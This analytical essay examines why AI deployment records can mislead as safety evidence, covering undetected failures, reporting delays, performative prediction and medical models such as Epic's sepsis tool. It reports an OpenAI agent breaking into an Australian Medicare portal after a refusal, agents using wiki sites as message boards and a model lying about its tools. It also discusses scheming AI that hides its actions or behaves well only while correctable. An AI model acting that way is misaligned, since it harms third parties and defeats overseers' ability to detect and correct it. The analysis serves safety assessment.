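Legal penalties could push in the other direction. Under SB-53, a California law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The maximum fine is also less than a millionth of OpenAI's valuation. And because the fines depend on what a company has promised, they may encourage it to promise less. Liability for the harm itself could deter companies much more strongly, if courts imposed it.

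Precise commitments would make it easier to judge how a developer chooses what to release. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An outsider can't tell from such a framework which test results would have stopped a release. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company might be stricter in practice.

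Several of the frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so a company could justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival had already released one. If companies do this, similar releases are not independent evidence of safety, because the later ones may be partly a response to the first.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change. Companies do not always publish a log of changes with reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely lowered its standard. If it has lowered its standard, a new release is weaker evidence of safety than an earlier one, even if the company says both met its framework.

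OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence of stricter standards. OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident, and it later refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its standard. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with additional safeguards even though both reached its highest risk level for cybersecurity. Reaching a published capability threshold does not prevent a release, so outsiders have to judge the safeguards as well.

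An independent audit could make an unsafe release less likely, but only if it happens before the decision and someone can act on it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they assessed a score of zero for involving internal auditors. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

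Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue harmful aims of its own. Six outside reviewers with limited access, each working about one day a week for three months, found problems that materially affected the scope of the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that it was unclear whether DeepMind used the argument in deciding to deploy the model. If DeepMind did not, the release is no evidence that it found the argument convincing.

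For Astra's release in September 2026, a Bayes factor near 1.5 is easier to defend than one near 9. OpenAI's claim concerned severe harm from skilled attackers, which is hard to test beforehand, and no outside body had to approve the decision. OpenAI did have good internal evidence about some kinds of misbehaviour, and it has since shown that it will sometimes refuse a release.

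## Failures that happen but are not recorded

A failure after release can count against a safety claim only if somebody notices and records it. The detection rate is the share of failures that are noticed and recorded. The calculations so far have mostly treated this rate as 100%, but it can be far lower.

### Correcting the bound

If a system fails with probability p on each use and people record each failure with probability d, a use produces a recorded failure with probability dp. After n uses without a recorded failure, the rule of three therefore limits dp, not p, to about 3/n. The bound on the failure rate itself is

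p ≈ 3/(dn)

If people record only 5% of failures, 3 million conversations without a recorded failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 50,000, instead of one in a million. Observing 150,000 conversations fully, without a failure, would give the same bound.

In the earlier example, a year of attacks with no recorded failures raised the observer's probability of safety from 0.7 to 0.96. Suppose she now learns that people had only a 5% chance of noticing a failure. The chance that an unsafe system would leave a clean record rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.955. The Bayes factor falls from 9.9 to 1.05, so the clean record raises her probability only from 0.7 to 0.71.

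Poor detection weakens the evidence from a clean record, but it does not weaken the evidence from a recorded failure if people are equally likely to notice a failure in a safe system and in an unsafe one. In that case d, the probability that a failure is noticed, cancels out of the comparison between the two.

The formula also assumes that every failure has the same chance of detection. If a monitor catches every instance of one kind of failure and none of another, equally common kind, d averages 50%, but no amount of use will bound the rate of the second kind.

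### How failures get lost

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages a harm must pass through to enter a public incident database. The harm has to be detectable. Someone has to recognise that an AI system caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 60% of cases passed each stage, fewer than 5% would reach the database.

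Often nobody notices a failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, such as crashes, from silent ones, where the software passes its standard health checks but does the task wrong. Engineers fix loud failures because their monitoring catches them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of its silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user found more of them than any automated check did. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent. The silent share of all failures may well be higher, because this count leaves out failures that nobody discovered.

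Some harms develop too slowly to produce an event that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependence and subtle persuasion as examples. By the time such a harm becomes visible, the developer may have replaced the model.

In other cases the victim knows about the harm but cannot trace it to the system. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

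Automated monitors miss failures that their designers did not anticipate, and a system might conceal what it is doing. Monitors also cannot flag conversations that privacy rules prevent them from reading. OpenAI's check of its forecasts left out several kinds of traffic for such reasons.

Finally, the operator may know about a failure and not report it. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said that fear of blame and worries about their careers discouraged them from reporting incidents. Companies also have to consider investors and lawsuits. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. US law only requires these filings to cover risks that matter to investors,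 so a company could legally omit many harms to other people.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal evaluation, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent broke in after it was refused some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

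Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
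| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed the breach during the first period. The company found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, conducted after the attack on Hugging Face, and then waited about four weeks before telling the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

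A record of OpenAI's intrusions compiled on 1 August would therefore have omitted this one. If outsiders learned of every failure 83 days after it happened, the last 83 days of any record would show no failures, and a record of the past year would cover only about nine months. An assessor can leave out the most recent months, but to decide how many, she has to know the usual delay, and she can measure that delay only for failures that somebody has found.

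Organizations other than AI companies also report failures slowly. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit which found that Services Australia took at least 50 days to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of the 165 data breaches it knew about. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) recounts how, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a wiki site in Germany, the company publicly acknowledged that they had used wiki sites as message boards.

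### Side effects of medicines

Researchers have measured detection rates more thoroughly for medicines. Drug regulators depend heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the side effects found by intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%. At a detection rate of 6%, a record with no reported failures would have to be about 17 times as long to support the same bound as it would if every failure were reported.

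People did not reliably report serious side effects either. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. Intensive monitoring presumably misses some side effects too, so the true rates of under-reporting may be higher.

Later studies show how much the rate varies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. But at one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. An assessor therefore can't safely apply a detection rate from one setting to another, even for a similar harm.

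*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* reports a survey in which about 38% of respondents admitted they had not always reported suspected reactions. Of those who had never reported one, 78% said they would have if they had noticed any. Encouraging these people to report would achieve little unless they also learned to recognise side effects.

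AI developers can often log everything a system does, which is one advantage they have over drug regulators. But a doctor usually knows which drugs a patient has taken, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not know that an AI system was involved.

### Estimating the detection rate

A developer can plant known failures in the traffic its monitors examine and count how many the monitors catch. If they catch all of 60 planted failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on the share they miss. The bound applies only to failures like the planted ones, and the developer can't plant a kind of failure it hasn't thought of.

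Independent auditors can also examine a random sample of use more thoroughly than routine monitoring does. If they find 20 failures and the monitoring had recorded five of them, its detection rate is about 25%. Drug researchers use a similar approach. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of adverse reactions ordinarily reported per 10,000 daily doses of two eye medicines with the number that active surveillance found.

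OpenAI's retrospective review in effect audits its earlier monitoring. Information Age reports that the company is using about 7,000 processors to search 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day, and has informed over 100 organisations of incidents. If OpenAI also published how many of these incidents its monitors flagged at the time, outsiders could estimate how well the monitors worked.

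Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of failures that two sources have both missed. Biologists developed such methods to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software. If the first source finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and n₁₂ cases appear in both, the estimated total is

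N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose a developer's monitors find 60 failures and users report 40, with 12 failures found by both. The monitors caught 12 of the 40 that users reported, which suggests a detection rate of 30%. The estimated total is therefore 60 / 0.30, or 200. The two sources together found 88 failures, so about 112 remain unknown.

This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. If both sources tend to include the same conspicuous failures, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 24 failures in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 100. If there were another 1,000 failures that could not appear in either source, the estimate would not change.

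*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of capture-recapture to deaths at sea and estimates that existing records include 62% to 81% of them. It warns that if the media repeat what other sources report, the method will underestimate the number of unrecorded deaths. The same problem would arise if an AI incident database and a developer both learned of failures from the news. Capture-recapture also needs some overlap between sources, so it can't estimate how many failures went unrecorded when none were recorded.

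### Incident databases and developers' figures

The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, held 9,218. Volunteers submit entries to the database, mostly from news articles, and the OECD monitor uses language models to sort news reports. Both are therefore skewed towards sudden, dramatic harms reported in English. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that technical incidents in which nobody dies are less likely to make the news. The OECD monitor can also overcount, because it groups articles over a four-day window and may treat later coverage of an incident as a new one.

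Neither database records how much people used the systems, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, takes its largest block of records from a single research site. It cautions that companies that disclose more appear more often, and that its counts cannot show how common failures are.

Developers have usage data and sometimes publish it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with others and estimated that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations with US users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, although a few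 entries covered many cases.

These estimates are rough. They depend on OpenAI's own measurement of which replies were undesirable, and they assume other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, partly because Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini. Developers also publish figures on the misuse they have stopped. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these figures reflect how much a company invests in detection and include harms it prevented.

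### Reporting duties in late 2026

California's SB-53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and the Medicare breach would presumably fall outside that definition too.

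New York's RAISE Act also applies only to a few leading developers, and it does not take effect until January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires the reports to be public.

In the European Union, the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It also requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some of those used in the administration of justice, to be reported to national authorities. But according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, recent amendments have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive.

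These laws may eventually make developers report more of the failures they know about, but they do much less to help anyone discover failures. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach would not have counted even if the law had covered it. If developers notice 10% of failures and report all of those, the other 90% still go unreported.

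### When reports increase

The expected number of recorded failures is n × p × d, the product of the amount of use, the failure rate and the detection rate. If use doubles and the detection rate triples, the expected number rises sixfold even though the system is no more dangerous, and it still triples if the system's failure rate halves.

Reports of side effects in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Medicines are unlikely to have become ten times as harmful in six years, so better reporting probably explains most of the rise. Publicity can also make failures seem to be increasing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent.

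Reports of failures can fall even when the failures themselves do not. Drug researchers have described the Weber effect, in which reports of side effects increase just after a drug goes on sale and then decline. If the same happens with AI models, a model could appear to become safer during its first year only because people have lost interest in reporting its faults.

The self-harm estimates show why exposure matters. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, but conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure grew, and a 10% probability that both grew. They assign most of the remaining 31% to the possibility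 that the data cannot settle the question.

Auditing a random sample of the same size, in the same way, every month keeps detection roughly constant. Failures should also count towards the month they happened rather than the month someone reported them. OpenAI disclosed many intrusions in the autumn of 2026, but it had begun searching for them that summer, and at least the Medicare breach happened before the search began. To learn whether its agents were becoming more dangerous, outsiders would need the number of intrusions per million agent runs in each month, with the same search applied to every month.

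## When use of the system changes the outcomes that judge it

Even a complete record can mislead if people acted on their beliefs about a system and so changed the outcomes. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth illustrate the problem with a waiter who is too busy to serve everyone well. He guesses which customers will tip well and gives them good service and the others poor service. The customers he favours do tip better, so he concludes that he is a good judge of customers.

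Suppose a waiter serves 100 tables and gives good service only to the 50 he expects to tip well. Suppose also that tips depend only on service, and that 80% of the tables he serves well tip well, compared with 40% of those he neglects. His predictions will be right for 40 of the 50 tables he favours and 30 of the 50 he neglects, or 70 out of 100, even though he has no ability to judge customers. Serving another 10,000 tables the same way would make him more confident but give him no better evidence. To test his judgement, he would have to serve some of the customers he expects to tip badly as well as he serves his favourites. If his judgement is good, the test will cost him tips.

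In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth analysed why people stay confident in judgements whose accuracy they have never tested. They argued that confidence depends on how often people receive positive and negative feedback, and on how much each kind matters to them. Positive feedback can be common even when the judgement is worthless. An employer might, in effect, pick applicants at random. If 70% of all applicants could do the job, and training raises the success rate of those he hires to 85%, he will mostly see successes. He could discover his lack of skill by comparing his hires with the applicants he rejected, but he never sees how those applicants would have turned out, just as a developer never sees how a model it held back would have turned out. People also tend to count their successes instead of looking for cases that could prove them wrong.

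### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this problem in machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case Z, its performative risk is its average loss on the outcomes that its own use produces:

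PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it fits the outcomes that its own use produces at least as well as any other model would fit them. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the outcomes that its own use would produce.

The bank could have two stable models. Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default at a low interest rate and 15% at a high one. The bank charges the low rate if it predicts 5% and the high rate if it predicts 15%, so either prediction will come true. If the bank predicts 15%, its records will contain no evidence that a prediction of 5% would also have come true, with a third as many defaults.

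An optimal model need not make correct predictions. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, each case has a feature X, either 1 or −1, and the chance of the outcome is 1/2 + μX + εθX. μ reflects the real difference between the two kinds of case, and ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. The model predicts 1/2 + θX. With squared-error loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

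If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for cases where X is 1, and the outcome occurs in 75% of them. The optimal model predicts 83% for the same cases, but the outcome occurs in only 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions push the outcomes further from 50:50, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so the people whose outcomes the model influences may still be worse off.

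Developers often respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes to the model have only small effects on the outcomes. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proposes a way to find stable models with exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method. But a stable model may still be a bad one. A review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under them never count against the model.

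### How a harmful medical model can look accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that uses the growth rate of a tumour to predict whether the patient will live another six months. It correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will live longer, so the hospital now treats only them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped.

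The following numbers, invented for illustration, assume that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Patients | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 80 |

Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast-growing ones.

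Before: (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60

After: (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71

Using the model led to 20 more deaths within six months, yet its AUC rose. The patients it harmed were those it had predicted would do worse, so their deaths made its predictions look more accurate.

Checking the model's calibration would reveal that something had changed. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. This model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, and only 20% of them now survive. But poor calibration after deployment does not prove harm, because a model that helped patients would also change their outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has been useless, because doctors either treat everyone as they did before or have changed the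 treatment only where it has no effect.

The hospital might retrain the model on the new outcomes. The new version would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. The model would then be calibrated and performatively stable, but withholding radiotherapy would still harm these patients.

To interpret a change in AUC, one has to know whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possible cases:

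| Earlier policy | Policy with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. These rules assume that patients fall into two groups, that doctors previously treated both groups alike and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals will meet all these conditions. The proof shows that a harmful model can look accurate, but not how often this happens. In the researchers' simulations, it happened without extreme treatment effects. The researchers also point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly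 on predictive performance, and that monitoring this would not protect patients against a harmful model that looks accurate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn hospitals which patients were likely to develop sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

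In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the university published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of only 0.63 and missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that, among 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic disputed the study's conclusions. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that hospitals choose the alert threshold, trading missed cases against false alarms, and that doctors might otherwise have missed those 183 patients.

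The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and, according to the university, dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well by that standard if it detects signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, but then doctors learn nothing new from it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024) tested a sepsis prediction model for this using 77,582 hospital stays. When they counted every prediction up to the patient's discharge, the model's AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis, it was 0.47, no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged only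 20% of sepsis cases before doctors acted, and 95% of its early alerts were false alarms.

The Epic model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after doctors had acted. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could partly have been relying on doctors' suspicions, but predictions also get harder when less information is available. To separate these explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it did depend on doctors' suspicions, but that this explains only part of its decline.

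Here, doctors' actions changed the predictions, rather than the other way round as in the radiotherapy example. In both cases, the agreement between prediction and outcome makes the model look more useful than it is. Epic responded to the study by Kamran and colleagues by pointing to organisations that had reported better patient outcomes with the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Better outcomes would be more relevant than a high AUC if the model caused them.

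Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before doctors had acted were counted. False alarms remained a problem, because at the threshold studied, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than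 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

The new version may also have influenced the outcomes that the researchers used to judge it. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture to look for infection. If a model flagged patients with failing organs at random, and its alerts raised the share who received both orders from 20% to 30%, flagged patients would seem 1.5 times as likely to have sepsis, even though the model had no skill.

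Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it had much effect, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on the total number of cases, but the total could stay the same if doctors ordered more tests for flagged patients and fewer for others. The comparison between versions might also favour the new one slightly, because only its scores triggered alerts during the study, while the old version ran silently. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

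### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A correct warning can look false if people act on it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the disease may not spread as predicted, and the forecast may seem wrong. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) calls such a prediction a self-defeating prophecy, the converse of the self-fulfilling prophecy that the sociologist Robert Merton made famous.

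van Amsterdam and colleagues describe the medical version, in which a model's accuracy falls because it has helped patients. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 20% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have 20 heart attacks, so the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50. The model has prevented 20 heart attacks, but someone who looks only at its AUC will think it is worthless and may withdraw it.

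The same problem affects forecasts about AI systems. OpenAI used a simulation to predict that GPT‑5.4 would lie about its tools in about 200 of every 100,000 replies, which was nearly right. If OpenAI had acted on the forecast and reduced the rate to 50 before release, the forecast would have looked four times too high. A developer can avoid this confusion by stating which version and safeguards a forecast assumes and recording any changes. If it changes the model, it can still test the forecast by running the original version in a simulation.

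When people have acted on a warning, the absence of harm is weak evidence about whether the warning was correct. Suppose a security team reports a flaw as dangerous and the company repairs it. The chance of a year without harm after the repair might be 98% if the flaw was dangerous and 99% if it was harmless. The Bayes factor of such a year is then 0.98/0.99, or almost 1. Other observations could be more informative. If the repaired server's logs record repeated attempts to exploit the flaw, the warning was probably right even though no attack succeeded.

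### Safeguards, users and attackers

An AI system's deployment record has the same weakness if safeguards prevent some of the failures the model would otherwise cause. Suppose a model writes harmful instructions in one of every 1,000 conversations on a sensitive subject, and a filter blocks 99% of them. Users will receive them in one of every 100,000 conversations. If the developer takes this low rate as proof that the filter is unnecessary and removes it, the rate will rise a hundredfold. A gap this large is plausible, since ChatGPT's standing instructions and software had an effect of that size in OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident.

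Filters and monitors can also produce evidence that seems to justify them. Suppose 1% of accounts break the rules, and a monitor flags accounts at random. If reviewers examine every flagged account but only one in 20 of the others, they will record violations in 1% of flagged accounts and 0.05% of the rest. Violations will seem 20 times as common among flagged accounts, even though the flags are random. Restrictions can have a similar effect. A nurse who asks about lethal doses and gets a refusal might rephrase the question several times. If the monitor treats repeated attempts as a sign of bad intent, it will count behaviour caused by the refusal as evidence against her.

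Users change their behaviour as they learn about a system. They may stop giving it tasks that it does badly, so recorded failures will fall without any improvement in the model. They may also come to trust it too much. If a model makes mistakes in 2% of its answers, and users check half of the answers and catch every mistake in those, 1% of all answers will contain an uncaught mistake. If users later check only a tenth of the answers, this share will rise to 1.8%. Complaints might even decrease, because users notice fewer mistakes.

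Attackers adapt more deliberately. Perdomo and colleagues treat people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a decision rule as a special case of performative prediction. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attacks that use familiar methods but only 20% of those that use a new one. If half of all attacks switch to the new method, the share that succeed rises from 5% to 42.5%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed. If the developer then updates the filter, attackers may look for another method. The success rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the developer's work, for instance if the most skilled attackers move to a competitor's model because it is easier to misuse.

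The theory of performative prediction only partly covers this situation. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two times produces the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption fails if attackers learn in between, so a filter that is stable against this month's attacks could fail next month. A failure rate measured in March describes the model together with its filter, users and attackers that month. Before applying the figure to June, an assessor needs to know which of these have changed.

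### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

Measuring the effect of using a system requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best way to do this for a medical model. Researchers would randomly choose which care-givers can use the model, then compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients would survive with the model and 50% without it, so the trial would reveal harm that does not show up in the AUC.

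Doctors generally regard such a trial as ethical only if experts are genuinely unsure which option is better. Such a trial is easiest to justify before people come to depend on a system. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have run both versions of the Epic model without sending alerts, but this was not feasible because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

Randomly withholding an AI safeguard can be much harder to justify. Suppose a harm occurs once in every million conversations, and a developer wants to know whether a filter halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 47 million conversations with the filter and as many without it. If the filter does halve the rate, about 24 harms would occur with it and 47 without it, so the trial would allow roughly 23 harms that the filter would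 have prevented. That might be acceptable if the harms were rude replies, but not if they were serious cyberattacks. The victims of an attack would also have no say in the trial, even if the users had agreed to take part.

Unlike doctors, developers can let the model write its reply, record it and then block it. This shows how often the model would fail without the filter and exposes nobody to the result. It cannot show what users would have done with the reply, or whether the model would have attracted more attackers without the filter.

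Comparing groups that already differ in their access to a system means that nobody has to withhold it deliberately, but the groups may also differ in other ways. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. If a study instead compares the same hospital before and after it adopts a model, other policies may have changed at the same time. With an AI safeguard such as a filter, attackers may also move from the protected group to the unprotected one, which would make the filter look more effective than it would be if everyone had it. Observers who discover a serious danger also have a duty to warn the unprotected group, even though the warning may spoil the comparison.

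When an experiment is impossible, researchers can use a causal model to estimate each person's outcome under different decisions. In the radiotherapy example, the model would show that treatment raises the chance of survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for the others, so doctors would know whom to treat. But a hospital that has always treated everyone has no data on untreated patients and would have to obtain them elsewhere. If doctors had treated only some patients, researchers would usually have to assume that the records contain every important reason for the doctors' choices. A causal model doesn't require anyone to withhold treatment for research, but if its assumptions are wrong, patients whose doctors rely on it will suffer the consequences without having agreed to an experiment.

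## Systems that may behave differently when it matters

Users and attackers change their behaviour as they learn about an AI system, and a capable enough system could also change its behaviour as it learns about them. If it had aims its developer would reject, it might behave well as long as people could correct it or switch it off. Its good record would then not show how it would behave once people could no longer do either.

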